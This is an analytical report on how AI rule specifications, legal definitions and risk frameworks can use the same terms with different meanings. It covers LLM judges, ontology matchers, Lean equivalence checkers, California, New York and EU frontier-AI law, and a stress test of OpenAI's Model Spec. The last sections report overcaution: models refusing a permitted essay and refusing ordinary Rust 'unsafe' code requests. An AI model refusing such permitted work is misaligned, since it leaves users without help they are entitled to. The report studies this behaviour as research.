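Under the unanimity rule, 97% of the rewrites that were supposed to preserve the policy passed at the first attempt. This doesn't tell us how often independently written policies match, because a language model produced the rewrites from one original to preserve its content. The more relevant result is how often the rewrites changed the judges' verdicts. Weng and colleagues measured this and subtracted how often verdicts changed when they reran the same prompt. For three of four small models, equivalent rewrites changed between 3.5% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond this baseline. For the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 1.1% and not statistically significant.

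DeepSeek-V3.2 had the oddest pattern. Moving the exceptions to a section at the front of the policy, which preserved all six dimensions, changed 9.1% of its verdicts beyond the baseline. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid", a real change in force, changed no more verdicts than rerunning the prompt did. The judges could only answer "safe" or "unsafe", which limited how well their verdicts could reflect a difference in force. But when a whole policy went from strict to lenient, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

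These results suggest that, at least with small models, a model's verdicts can differ when two specifications agree and match when they don't, so comparing verdicts is an unreliable test of agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one larger judge in the study, showed no excess changes under equivalent rewrites, so false alarms may become rarer as models improve. But its excess was only 1.2% when "should avoid" replaced "must not", so matching verdicts from a better model still wouldn't establish that two rules are equally binding.

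### Can people disagree if they mean different things?

A and B define "irreversible" differently in their glossaries, so it has seemed obvious so far that they mean different things by it. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer about meaning from such differences, and about whether people who mean different things by a word can really disagree.

A common argument in ethics is that two people who genuinely disagree about whether an act is right must mean the same thing by "right", because otherwise they would be talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. In one of their examples, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree on how it tastes, and each may be speaking truly by their own threshold for "spicy". But cooks who have agreed to call a dish spicy tend to stop adding spice,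 so Oscar and Callie have a real conflict about where the threshold should be. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how to use a word that people carry on by using the word.

They also apply the idea to a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker says it is, following the United Nations in counting severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other says it isn't, following a former US Justice Department definition that required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment. Each is right by their own definition, but they still disagree because they hold incompatible views about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

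In *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh defend shared meaning as the default in moral and legal disputes. Their first argument uses Plunkett and Sundell's reasoning against them. If two speakers mean different things by "torture" because they apply the word differently, they probably also differ about which moral and legal questions the definition is supposed to settle. By the same reasoning, they would then share no question about which definition is better.

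Their second argument starts from how people treat their own definitions. If a speaker's habits of use alone fixed what a word meant, a lawyer who defined torture as giving candy to prisoners would speak truly whenever he applied that definition. No lawyer would accept this about himself. He treats his definition as an attempt to get something right, and he expects to correct it in light of statutes, precedents and other people's arguments. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that we should normally interpret him and an opponent who defines torture differently as talking about the same thing, with at least one of them mistaken about it.

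They allow exceptions to this default. "Defamation" can cover different things in England and the United States, and "consideration" has slightly different meanings in the English law of contract and of restitution. The default also doesn't apply when people care more about their own understanding of a term than about coordinating with others. A glossary that defines "irreversible" for one specification looks like such a case, so on either view A and B probably use the word in two senses.

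The dispute matters more for terms that no glossary defines. Suppose two specifications forbid "harm" without defining it, and the agents built to them sort cases differently. For Plunkett and Sundell, the different usage is evidence that the two terms have different extensions, which would make an equality between them false. For Schroeter and colleagues, both authors may well mean the same thing by "harm", so the equality could be true and one of the agents could be misapplying the term. The agents behave differently on both accounts, so a reviewer who wants to predict behaviour has to compare how each side would apply the term, even if the authors meant the same thing.

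Neither account supports treating a difference between definitions as mere terminology. Schroeter and colleagues expect people who are being honest with each other to drop a word once they realise they are negotiating over it, and to discuss the real issue in terms they share. Their counterexample is a dispute in the US Senate over the meaning of "infrastructure", when the real question was whether to pass measures on education, health and eldercare. Between A and B, the real question is whether the agent should ask before it does something that only an administrator can undo.

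## How often do people and programs mistake similar terms for equal ones?

People can drop or define a disputed word only once they notice that they use it differently. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people differ in what they mean by common words and whether they are aware of it.

### What people assume about shared words

The first experiment had 1,799 participants in the United States. Each was given one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Abraham Lincoln, and saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians. For each pair, they chose which was more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. Participants saw every question twice and repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't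 choosing at random.

Marti and colleagues then grouped participants who had answered alike about the same target. Their clustering method doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It adds a group only if that predicts the answers sufficiently better, after allowing for how often people contradict themselves. With about 100 participants per target, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate the number of groups in the wider population, the researchers used ecologists' method for estimating how many species are missing from a sample. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, found similar numbers of groups.

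The number of variants matters because no single variant was common to nearly all participants. The chance that two random participants belonged to the same group was only about 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the animal, and 13% to 33% for politicians.

Participants expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even people whose answer hardly anyone shared usually thought they were in the majority. Participants' guesses rose reliably only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed.

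The variants in these results are differences in what people associate with a word, and the results don't measure how often two people apply it to different things. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still pick out the same penguins. A politician's name refers to one person, whatever people think of him. So the 14% to 70% range is not the chance that a mapping between two specifications is correct.

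People could agree more often or less often on terms in rules than on animals. A glossary can remove much of the variation, but "harm" has a less clear boundary than "penguin", so people who associate different things with it probably also put its boundary in different places. The overconfidence seems more relevant to mapping than the number of variants. A reviewer who equates two terms without reading their definitions is guessing that another author chose the same boundary, and people seem to make such guesses too readily. Nobody in the experiment had glossaries to compare, so the bias may be smaller in a reviewer who has both at hand.

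### Language models that match vocabularies

Researchers have tested matching programs on much larger sets of terms, often in medicine, where several big vocabularies cover the same diseases and drugs. They usually report precision, the share of the program's mappings that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct mappings that the program finds.

*GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) describes a matcher built around language models. One model writes a definition of each term from its label, synonyms and broader terms. For each term, the program then finds the ten terms in the other vocabulary with the most similar descriptions, and a second model answers yes or no to whether the two terms in each pair refer to the same thing. The program keeps a pair only if the model's probability of "yes" and the similarity score both pass a threshold of 0.9. Finally, it adds the pairs found by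 a simple program that compares names.

| Subject of the two vocabularies | GenOM: precision | GenOM: recall | Names only: precision | Names only: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 74.7% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 68.7% |
| Drugs | 95.7% | 62.2% | 98.1% | 57.4% |
| Anatomy | 90.2% | 67.4% | 97.9% | 65.5% |
| Diseases (OMIM and ORDO) | 83.4% | 64.3% | 83.4% | 49.7% |
| Diseases (NCIT and DOID) | 86.6% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 77.2% |

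Between 4% and 25% of GenOM's mappings were wrong by the benchmark's standard. The language models found more of the correct mappings than name matching alone in all five tasks, but their precision was lower in four. Medical vocabularies suit name matching because their editors work hard to give each concept a distinctive name. Two sets of house rules are written without that care, so a name they share is weaker evidence that they mean the same thing by it.

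In one error, GenOM equated biperiden with its salt, biperiden hydrochloride. Both generated definitions stressed that the substance is an anticholinergic agent used for Parkinson's symptoms. Song and colleagues conclude that added definitions can make closely related concepts look even more alike. Confusing these two could matter in a rule that caps a dose by weight, since part of the salt's weight is not biperiden. Definitions still helped overall. In one of the disease tasks, the model ranked the right counterpart first in 86.0% of cases with definitions, up from 62.5% without them.

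The benchmark's own answers are also questionable. It lists "quetiapine-containing product" and "quetiapine" as equal, although the first is a medicine and the second is its active ingredient. The model lost a point for rejecting this pair. A matcher tuned to score well on such answers learns to accept some mappings that would be false in a careful comparison of rules.

GenOM's figures also depend on its settings. The judging model was Qwen2.5-32B, which is now old, and newer models may do better. When Song and colleagues tried a smaller model on vocabularies with very fine distinctions, loosening the similarity threshold quickly produced many more false mappings. The wording of the prompt can matter too. With vague prompts about whether two concepts were equivalent, the model often judged almost no pairs equivalent. GenOM's test is whether two concepts refer to the same real-world entity,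 while the prompt of *AgentMap* (2026), another matcher, also requires the "same level of specificity". Biperiden and its salt would arguably fail that condition.

Other studies from 2026 separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections or count them directly. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models both correct and falsified definitions of software terms, without web access. One model caught 96.2% of the falsified definitions but also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 seemed to lean the other way. It often engaged correctly with a falsified definition but then accepted it. A reviewer who wants to avoid hidden disagreement would be safer with the first model, but would have to restore most of the correct mappings by hand.

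In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), a domain expert judged 85 of 429 links proposed by a language model (about one in five) to be invalid. The links include relations other than equality, so this isn't a rate of false equalities. The paper also reports a combined precision and recall score of 0.890 on a test set of those 429 links and 500 random pairs. Accepting all 429 links and rejecting every random pair gives exactly this result, so the score doesn't account for correct links that the model never proposed.

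*CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark for vocabularies written by language models, warns that matching by meaning can produce false positives on short labels, especially formulaic ones that begin with "has" or "is". Predicates in formal rules often look like this, for example "is_sensitive" and "is_confidential". Identical labels can also lead to false matches. In a small test by Rovai, both language models equated two different classes called "event".

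### Checkers of whole statements

A program can also compare whole statements instead of single terms. Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and language models now translate ordinary mathematics into it. Researchers often judge a translation by checking whether it is equivalent to a trusted reference.

Logical equivalence is too easy to prove to show that two statements mean the same thing. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent in Lean, because its mathematical library proves both, and any two proven statements imply each other. BEq+, an existing checker, tries to avoid this by restricting how a program may prove one statement from the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires a chain of permitted steps from each statement to the other, such as rearranging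 its parts or rewriting it with an equation from the library. Its program also checks whether each finished proof uses the other statement.

They compared the two checkers on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection of theorem translations with human labels:

| | SemantEq | BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs accepted, of 369 | 242 | 228 |
| Non-equivalent pairs accepted, of 934 | 0 | 10 |
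| Precision | 100% | 95.8% |
| Recall | 65.6% | 61.8% |

Li and colleagues set some of the labels in this comparison themselves. They reviewed the 471 pairs that the collection had labelled equivalent and changed 102 to non-equivalent, often because their own tools could not confirm equivalence. The original annotators had judged whether a translation was faithful to the ordinary text, which is a slightly different question, so the changes don't show that people were wrong 22% of the time. SemantEq also came out ahead under the original labels. It made no false acceptances in this comparison, but Li and colleagues know of one on other pairs from the collection.

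They also assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to probe the checkers' weaknesses. BEq+ accepted 54 of them, including all 18 in which one statement made an extra claim that was easy to prove. SemantEq accepted none. The BEq+ result shows how much an error rate depends on which pairs are tested. It isn't an estimate of BEq+'s usual error rate, because the set included every pair that BEq+ had already got wrong.

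A more capable prover can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs for 104 pairs of non-equivalent statements. It proved that each statement implied the other for 43 pairs under one of four prompts and for 45 under another. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid, but SemantEq's proof inspection rejected all of them as evidence that the statements make the same claim.

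*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks, each with an English description and a formal specification that a person wrote in Lean. A language model writes its own specification from the description and must prove it equivalent to the human one. This check was sound, but the audit found arguable errors in 80 of the human specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 cases, for example, the specification used "P and Q" where it should have used "if P, then Q".

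The three AI systems in the audit proved 307 equivalences, counting each task once per run, and 7 of these involved a flawed human specification. Three of the seven model-written specifications repeated the human author's mistake, and two relied on the same faulty definition supplied with the task. The other two proofs were vacuous because, for some input, no program could satisfy either specification. Sosso and colleagues conclude that a successful equivalence check does not guarantee that a specification is faithful to the text.

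The low number is fairly encouraging for teams that compare separate drafts to find mistakes. The systems usually didn't repeat the human errors, so the comparison exposed them.

### How close are these tasks to comparing specifications?

None of these error rates carries over directly to the terms of two independently written specifications. GenOM matches medical concepts against a list of accepted answers, and no such list exists for "irreversible" in A and B. SemantEq and CLEVER compare statements whose symbols already have fixed meanings, so a false mapping would occur before their comparison starts. The difficulty with proven theorems is mostly limited to mathematics. A library of mathematical facts cannot prove that an agent must ask before deleting a file, so two rules about deletion don't become equivalent just because both are provable.

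*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) probably has the closest task. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions. Another model decided which conditions in different trees expressed the same concept, and a solver then listed the cases where two trees gave different results. This is the comparison of A and B on a larger scale, with a language model writing the bridge axioms.

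Vernie and Grabmair did not measure how often the matching was right, and they argue that doing so is infeasible. No benchmark exists for matching formal versions of legal rules, and building one would require settling the ambiguities under study. They expect two legal experts would often disagree about the right matches. Instead, they ran each of three candidate models five times and chose the one that gave the most consistent matches. They acknowledge that a consistent model could match unrelated concepts every time.

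Their trees all came from the same legal text, so a shared term is more likely to have one meaning there than in independent specifications. Vernie and Grabmair also cite an earlier finding by Macilenti and colleagues that a prompting method that had worked on public benchmarks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished set of mappings. Published scores may therefore overstate how well such methods work. The method failed on pairs in which one concept was broader than the other, which is how the two senses of "irreversible" are related.

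### Why a low error rate can still produce many false mappings

To estimate what share of a matcher's mappings are wrong, we need to know both its error rate and how many of the pairs it examines are true matches. Suppose two specifications have 30 terms each, so there are 900 possible pairs, and 20 of these are true matches. A program finds 90% of the true matches and wrongly accepts only 1% of the other 880 pairs. It then reports 18 correct mappings and about 9 false ones, so about a third of its mappings are wrong.

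In general, if there are $N$ pairs and $t$ true matches, and the program has recall $r$ and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the remaining pairs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rt}{rt + f(N-t)} = \frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 880} \approx 0.67$$

The problem gets worse with longer specifications, because doubling the terms on each side quadruples the number of pairs. If each specification had 60 terms and there were 40 true matches, the same program would report 36 correct mappings and about 36 false ones.

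The rate of 1% is not pessimistic, since BEq+ wrongly accepted 10 of 934 non-equivalent pairs (just over 1%). Its precision was still 95.8% because 28% of the pairs in that test were equivalent. On our 900 pairs, a program with the same rates would report about 12 correct mappings and 9 false ones. SemantEq made no errors in 934 pairs, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or nearly three false mappings in 880.

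A single accuracy figure would hide all this. The program in the example makes about 11 errors in 900 decisions, two missed matches and nine false ones, so it is almost 99% accurate, but a program that never reported a match would be 98% accurate. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026), which used language models to convert the records of two groups of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls to one format, similarly argues that a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a mapping that the evidence supports from one that merely has a plausible label.

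The calculation unrealistically assumes that all 880 wrong pairs are equally likely to be accepted. Hardly any program would equate "approval" with "payroll file". Most false mappings will come from a few close pairs. If there are 30 of these and the program accepts 30% of them, we again get nine false mappings, although a test on random pairs might have found no errors. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* acknowledges that its own random pairs are easier than real ones for this reason.

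A program can make fewer false mappings by letting each term match only once. GenOM allows several matches per term, and Song and colleagues note that this makes false positives more likely. If the program always chose the correct match when one existed, the 18 correct mappings in the example would leave 12 unmatched terms on each side. These form 144 pairs, so an error rate of 1% would add only one or two false mappings. But the restriction doesn't prevent false mappings of terms that have no equal on the other side. For example, "irreversible" in A has no equal in B, but the program can still match it with B's term of the same name.

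## Which terms in rules for AI systems look the same and differ?

Laws and standards for AI developers share many terms, such as "catastrophic risk", "deploy", "risk" and "provider". Some of these terms mean the same thing in two documents, and a reviewer should map them as equal. Others differ in ways that are hard to notice until someone looks for a case that only one definition covers.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

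California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a large loss in a single incident. The loss has to be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident also has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

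- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different term. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amendment, as printed in January in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "catastrophic risk" as California does, with the same three exclusions and no visible differences except in typography, such as "fifty" for "50". Illinois has since adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)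 calls virtually identical.

A reviewer should therefore map the California and New York terms as equal, although words inside the two identical definitions may differ in meaning. Both definitions refer to a "frontier developer", which both laws define as a "person" who has trained a frontier model. New York's definition of "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, while SB 53's own list of definitions has no entry for the word. If a state agency trained a frontier model, it would not be a frontier developer in New York, so its model could not pose a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, however dangerous it was. In California, the result would depend on how a court read "person". The definitions also name assault and extortion without specifying whose criminal law defines them. If each state applied its own, any difference in how they define these crimes would also change what counts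 as a "catastrophic risk".

A summary of a statute can introduce a difference more easily than the statutes themselves do. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the thresholds as "50 or more people" and at least $1 billion, while the law sets them at more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. The two therefore differ at exactly 50 people and exactly $1 billion. A solver comparing them would find these cases immediately, but most human readers would miss them.

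### Equal terms in unequal rules

Both states also define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about and certain deaths or injuries after a loss of control. However, a developer in California has 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it. In New York it has 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. A developer that files its report after ten days complies with California's rule and breaks New York's. (Both states have a 24-hour deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

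Other duties differ in smaller ways. Both laws require large developers, meaning those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Two vague sentences on outside testing might be enough in California but not in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* correctly describes the definitions of catastrophic risk as the same, but its description of the required documents as identical is slightly too strong, at least for the January print.

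Both laws have a procedure for accepting a federal rule in place of their own reporting requirements. The responsible state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. In California, a developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rule, and then does so, counts as complying with the state's reporting rule.

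This procedure relies on the one-way relation described earlier, in which a stricter rule can stand in for a more lenient one. Suppose a federal rule used the same definition of an incident but allowed seven days for the report. California could accept it as stricter than its own 15-day rule. New York would struggle to justify accepting it, because its deadline is 72 hours. A reviewer who treated the two states' reporting rules as interchangeable because they use the same defined term would get one of these answers wrong.

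### Terms that changed within one bill

New York's earlier wording is a better example of false friends, which are terms with the same or similar names but different extensions. S. 6953-A, an earlier print of the New York State Senate's RAISE bill, uses the term "critical harm". A later print, S. 6953-B, became law, and the 2026 amendment then replaced it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes "catastrophic risk" as relying on the same general categories of model conduct as the term it replaced, with revised language. A reviewer who reads this could wrongly equate the two terms.

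One term refers to a harm and the other to a risk of harm, so strictly they can't be equal, but we can still compare the harms they cover. In the earlier print, a critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with limited human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime can be any in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

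Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon to a terrorist, and the weapon kills 60 people. That death toll is above the threshold for "catastrophic risk" but below the one for "critical harm". Now suppose a model runs the machinery in a warehouse complex and sets the complex on fire on its user's orders. Nobody gets hurt, but the damage comes to $2 billion. Arson is a crime that requires intent or recklessness, so this would be a critical harm under the earlier print. But arson is not on the later list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. The model did what its user wanted, so it did not evade anyone's control, and it had legitimate access to the machinery, so there was no cyberattack. In NIST's terms, the two sets of harms intersect.

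Both versions use the word "deploy", which makes the difference in its meaning easier to miss. In the earlier print, a developer deploys a frontier model by using it or by making it available to others, with exceptions for purposes such as development and evaluation. In the amendment, only making it available to a third party counts. A company that uses a new model to run its own payroll has therefore deployed it under the earlier print but not under the amendment.

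That difference affects the earlier print's rule against a large developer deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A reviewer who equated "deploy" in this rule with "deploy" in a rule where it means only release to third parties would miss every case of dangerous internal use. The amended act defines the word more narrowly but addresses internal use through separate duties to assess its risks and report on them, so a reviewer can't conclude from the definition that the act ignores the payroll model.

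The definition of "frontier model" changed as well. The earlier print includes models that a developer makes by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs. The amendment has no such provision, so a small distilled model that took far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train would be a frontier model only under the earlier print.

### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

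The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, so a mapping between European and American law might well pair it with "catastrophic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. Recital 110, in the explanatory text before the articles, gives an open list of examples, including major accidents, negative effects on democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

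| | "Catastrophic risk" (California and New York) | "Critical harm" (earlier New York print) | "Systemic risk" (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No number of victims or sum of money |
| Causes covered | Help with weapons; cyberattacks and four kinds of crime without human oversight; evasion of control | Weapons; many kinds of crime with limited human intervention | An open list that includes accidents and effects on democracy |
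| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market |

Suppose a popular model gives millions of voters false information about when and how to vote. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so there is no catastrophic risk in the American sense. But the recital mentions false content and effects on democratic processes, so this is a strong candidate for a systemic risk.

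The reverse case is less obvious. Suppose a California company trains a frontier model only for its own use there, and the model could evade control and destroy $2 billion of local property. This would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is hard to see how a model that isn't on the EU market could have a significant impact on that market. Both terms do apply in some cases, such as when a model sold in the US and the EU could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. These terms therefore intersect too, and a reviewer who equates them would miss both the example of the voters and that of the Californian model.

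Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU. A large American developer may therefore have to assess the same model under the definitions of both catastrophic and systemic risk, and finding no catastrophic risk doesn't settle whether there is a systemic one.

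### "Risk" and "provider" in three frameworks

Companies often use two voluntary documents alongside the AI Act. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is US government guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and accredited bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. To avoid doing the same work three times, companies use crosswalks, tables that match clauses of one document with clauses of another.

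Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that crosswalks between individual controls, the measures each document calls for, are useful but flatten three differences that better wording can't remove:

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| Governed subject | AI systems and the roles of the companies behind them | The management of risk over a system's life | An organisation's management system |
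| Conception of risk | Categories fixed in advance, mostly by a system's purpose | Something to measure repeatedly in context | Something an organisation assesses and keeps improving |

Even within the EU AI Act, "risk" and "high-risk" are based on different criteria. *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. But as Dhiman explains, a system's category depends primarily on whether its intended purpose is on a list in the Act, which includes credit scoring and some uses in education and employment.

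If a bank thoroughly tests its credit-scoring system under the NIST framework and finds that little risk remains, the system is still high-risk under the AI Act. Now suppose a company sells an app that plans routes for ski tourers, and its tests show a high risk because the app often leads people into avalanche terrain. The app is not high-risk under the Act if its purpose is not on the Act's list and it doesn't fall under the separate rules for regulated products. So "high-risk" in the Act and "high risk" in a NIST-style assessment intersect, but each covers systems that the other doesn't, and a table that equates them is wrong. Dhiman recommends recording each framework's verdict separately, so that a favourable measurement never overrides a legal category.

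According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the most consequential change in the July 2026 amendments to the Act was postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Dhiman gives December 2027 as the new date for systems on the list. The bank's system can therefore be high-risk well before the high-risk duties apply, and a mapping based on which duties apply would give different answers before and after that date.

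"Provider" also has different meanings in the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes AI providers from AI producers, according to Dhiman's list of its roles, which suggests that a provider in the ISO sense need not have produced the system. For example, a cloud company might offer its customers a medical triage tool that another firm built and sells under its own name. The cloud company looks like a provider in the ISO sense, but under the AI Act it is more likely to be a distributor, a separate role with different duties. A crosswalk that matches the two terms could lead the cloud company to take on the other firm's duties, or to assume that its own certificate covers them.

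The NIST framework gives a reviewer even less to match. It organises its guidance around four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The framework is voluntary, so a company using it can call itself a provider without taking on a legal duty by doing so.

Two controls that seem to be about the same thing can also differ in their governed subject. For example, an organisation may require teams to check their training data, and an auditor may find that this policy meets ISO/IEC 42001. Article 10 of the AI Act, however, sets data requirements for each high-risk system. If one team's records for its credit-scoring model are incomplete, the organisation can have a good policy and a valid certificate while that system breaks the law. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the statute.

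Under the AI Act, once the EU adopts harmonised standards, a system that conforms to one of them will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This works like a one-way mapping made by a legislator, since conformity with the standard supports a conclusion about the law, but the law doesn't require anyone to use the standard. Until such standards exist, a reviewer who infers legal conformity from an ISO certificate is adding that mapping without authority.

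Dhiman compared documents, built a taxonomy from them and illustrated it with two worked examples. He has not tested the taxonomy in the field or counted how often published crosswalks lead companies into mistakes. The differences are fairly easy to confirm in the documents, but it is less clear whether his taxonomy would prevent the mistakes. One of its rows groups the AI Act's risk-management article with two NIST functions and an ISO clause under "risk and impact assessment". Dhiman means this as a shared subject, and he keeps the three verdicts apart elsewhere, but someone who copied only that row into a spreadsheet would have another crosswalk of the sort he criticises.

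### One text read in several ways

Readers can also disagree about a term within a single document that sets out a developer's rules for its models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied this with OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification of its kind that was public at the time.

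The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud is certain to halve IT costs. Neutral requests often didn't force a difficult choice, so the researchers also generated versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. This produced over 410,000 requests, from which they selected a more varied set of 300,000.

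Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, a model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers then used the scale to score the twelve answers. Their measure of disagreement is

$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{STD}\bigl(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\bigr)$$

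where $x$ is the request, $M$ is a group of models, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two values, and $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model $i$ for value $v$. In words, they took the standard deviation of the scores for each value and kept the larger one. They counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at that level at least two models are 3 or more points apart. One might be neutral about a value while another strongly favours it.

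More than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree about ordinary requests. They are also weak evidence of how models interpret a particular wording, because the twelve models came from four companies with different training data and rules. A Claude model and Grok 4, for example, may answer differently only because their developers wanted different behaviour.

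The five OpenAI models are a better test because OpenAI trained them all to comply with the same Model Spec. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues still found 26,295 requests on which these five disagreed strongly. But models that share a specification can differ in size and training, so this disagreement may not come from the text either. One example, from the paper's wider set of models, is a request for code that uses "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" marks code that the compiler can't fully check for memory errors. Using it is a normal part of Rust programming. Several larger models refused the request, while smaller ones answered it. The larger models may have treated Rust's technical term as the everyday word, which would make it a false friend.

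### Does disagreement point to faults in the text?

To connect disagreement with the Model Spec, Zhang and colleagues gave three models its complete text and had them judge whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with it. An answer failed if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five OpenAI models pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
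| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the answers to a request differ more, all five are less likely to pass, as expected, since any one of them may break a rule. The share of requests with five failures, in the last column, also rises, from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. This is less expected, because varied answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. If all of them fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

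Some of Zhang and colleagues' examples fit this explanation well. In one, giving the user potentially harmful information would break safety rules, but refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". Still, failure by all five models doesn't prove that the text is at fault, because all five can break a clear rule. Zhang and colleagues base the connection on examples they examined and do not count the faulty rules behind the failures.

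All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec's principle that no topic is off limits, and they point to a similar example in the Spec, where the model is supposed to help a tobacco company. Even if that reading is wrong, the models' similar behavior doesn't show that they all follow the text.

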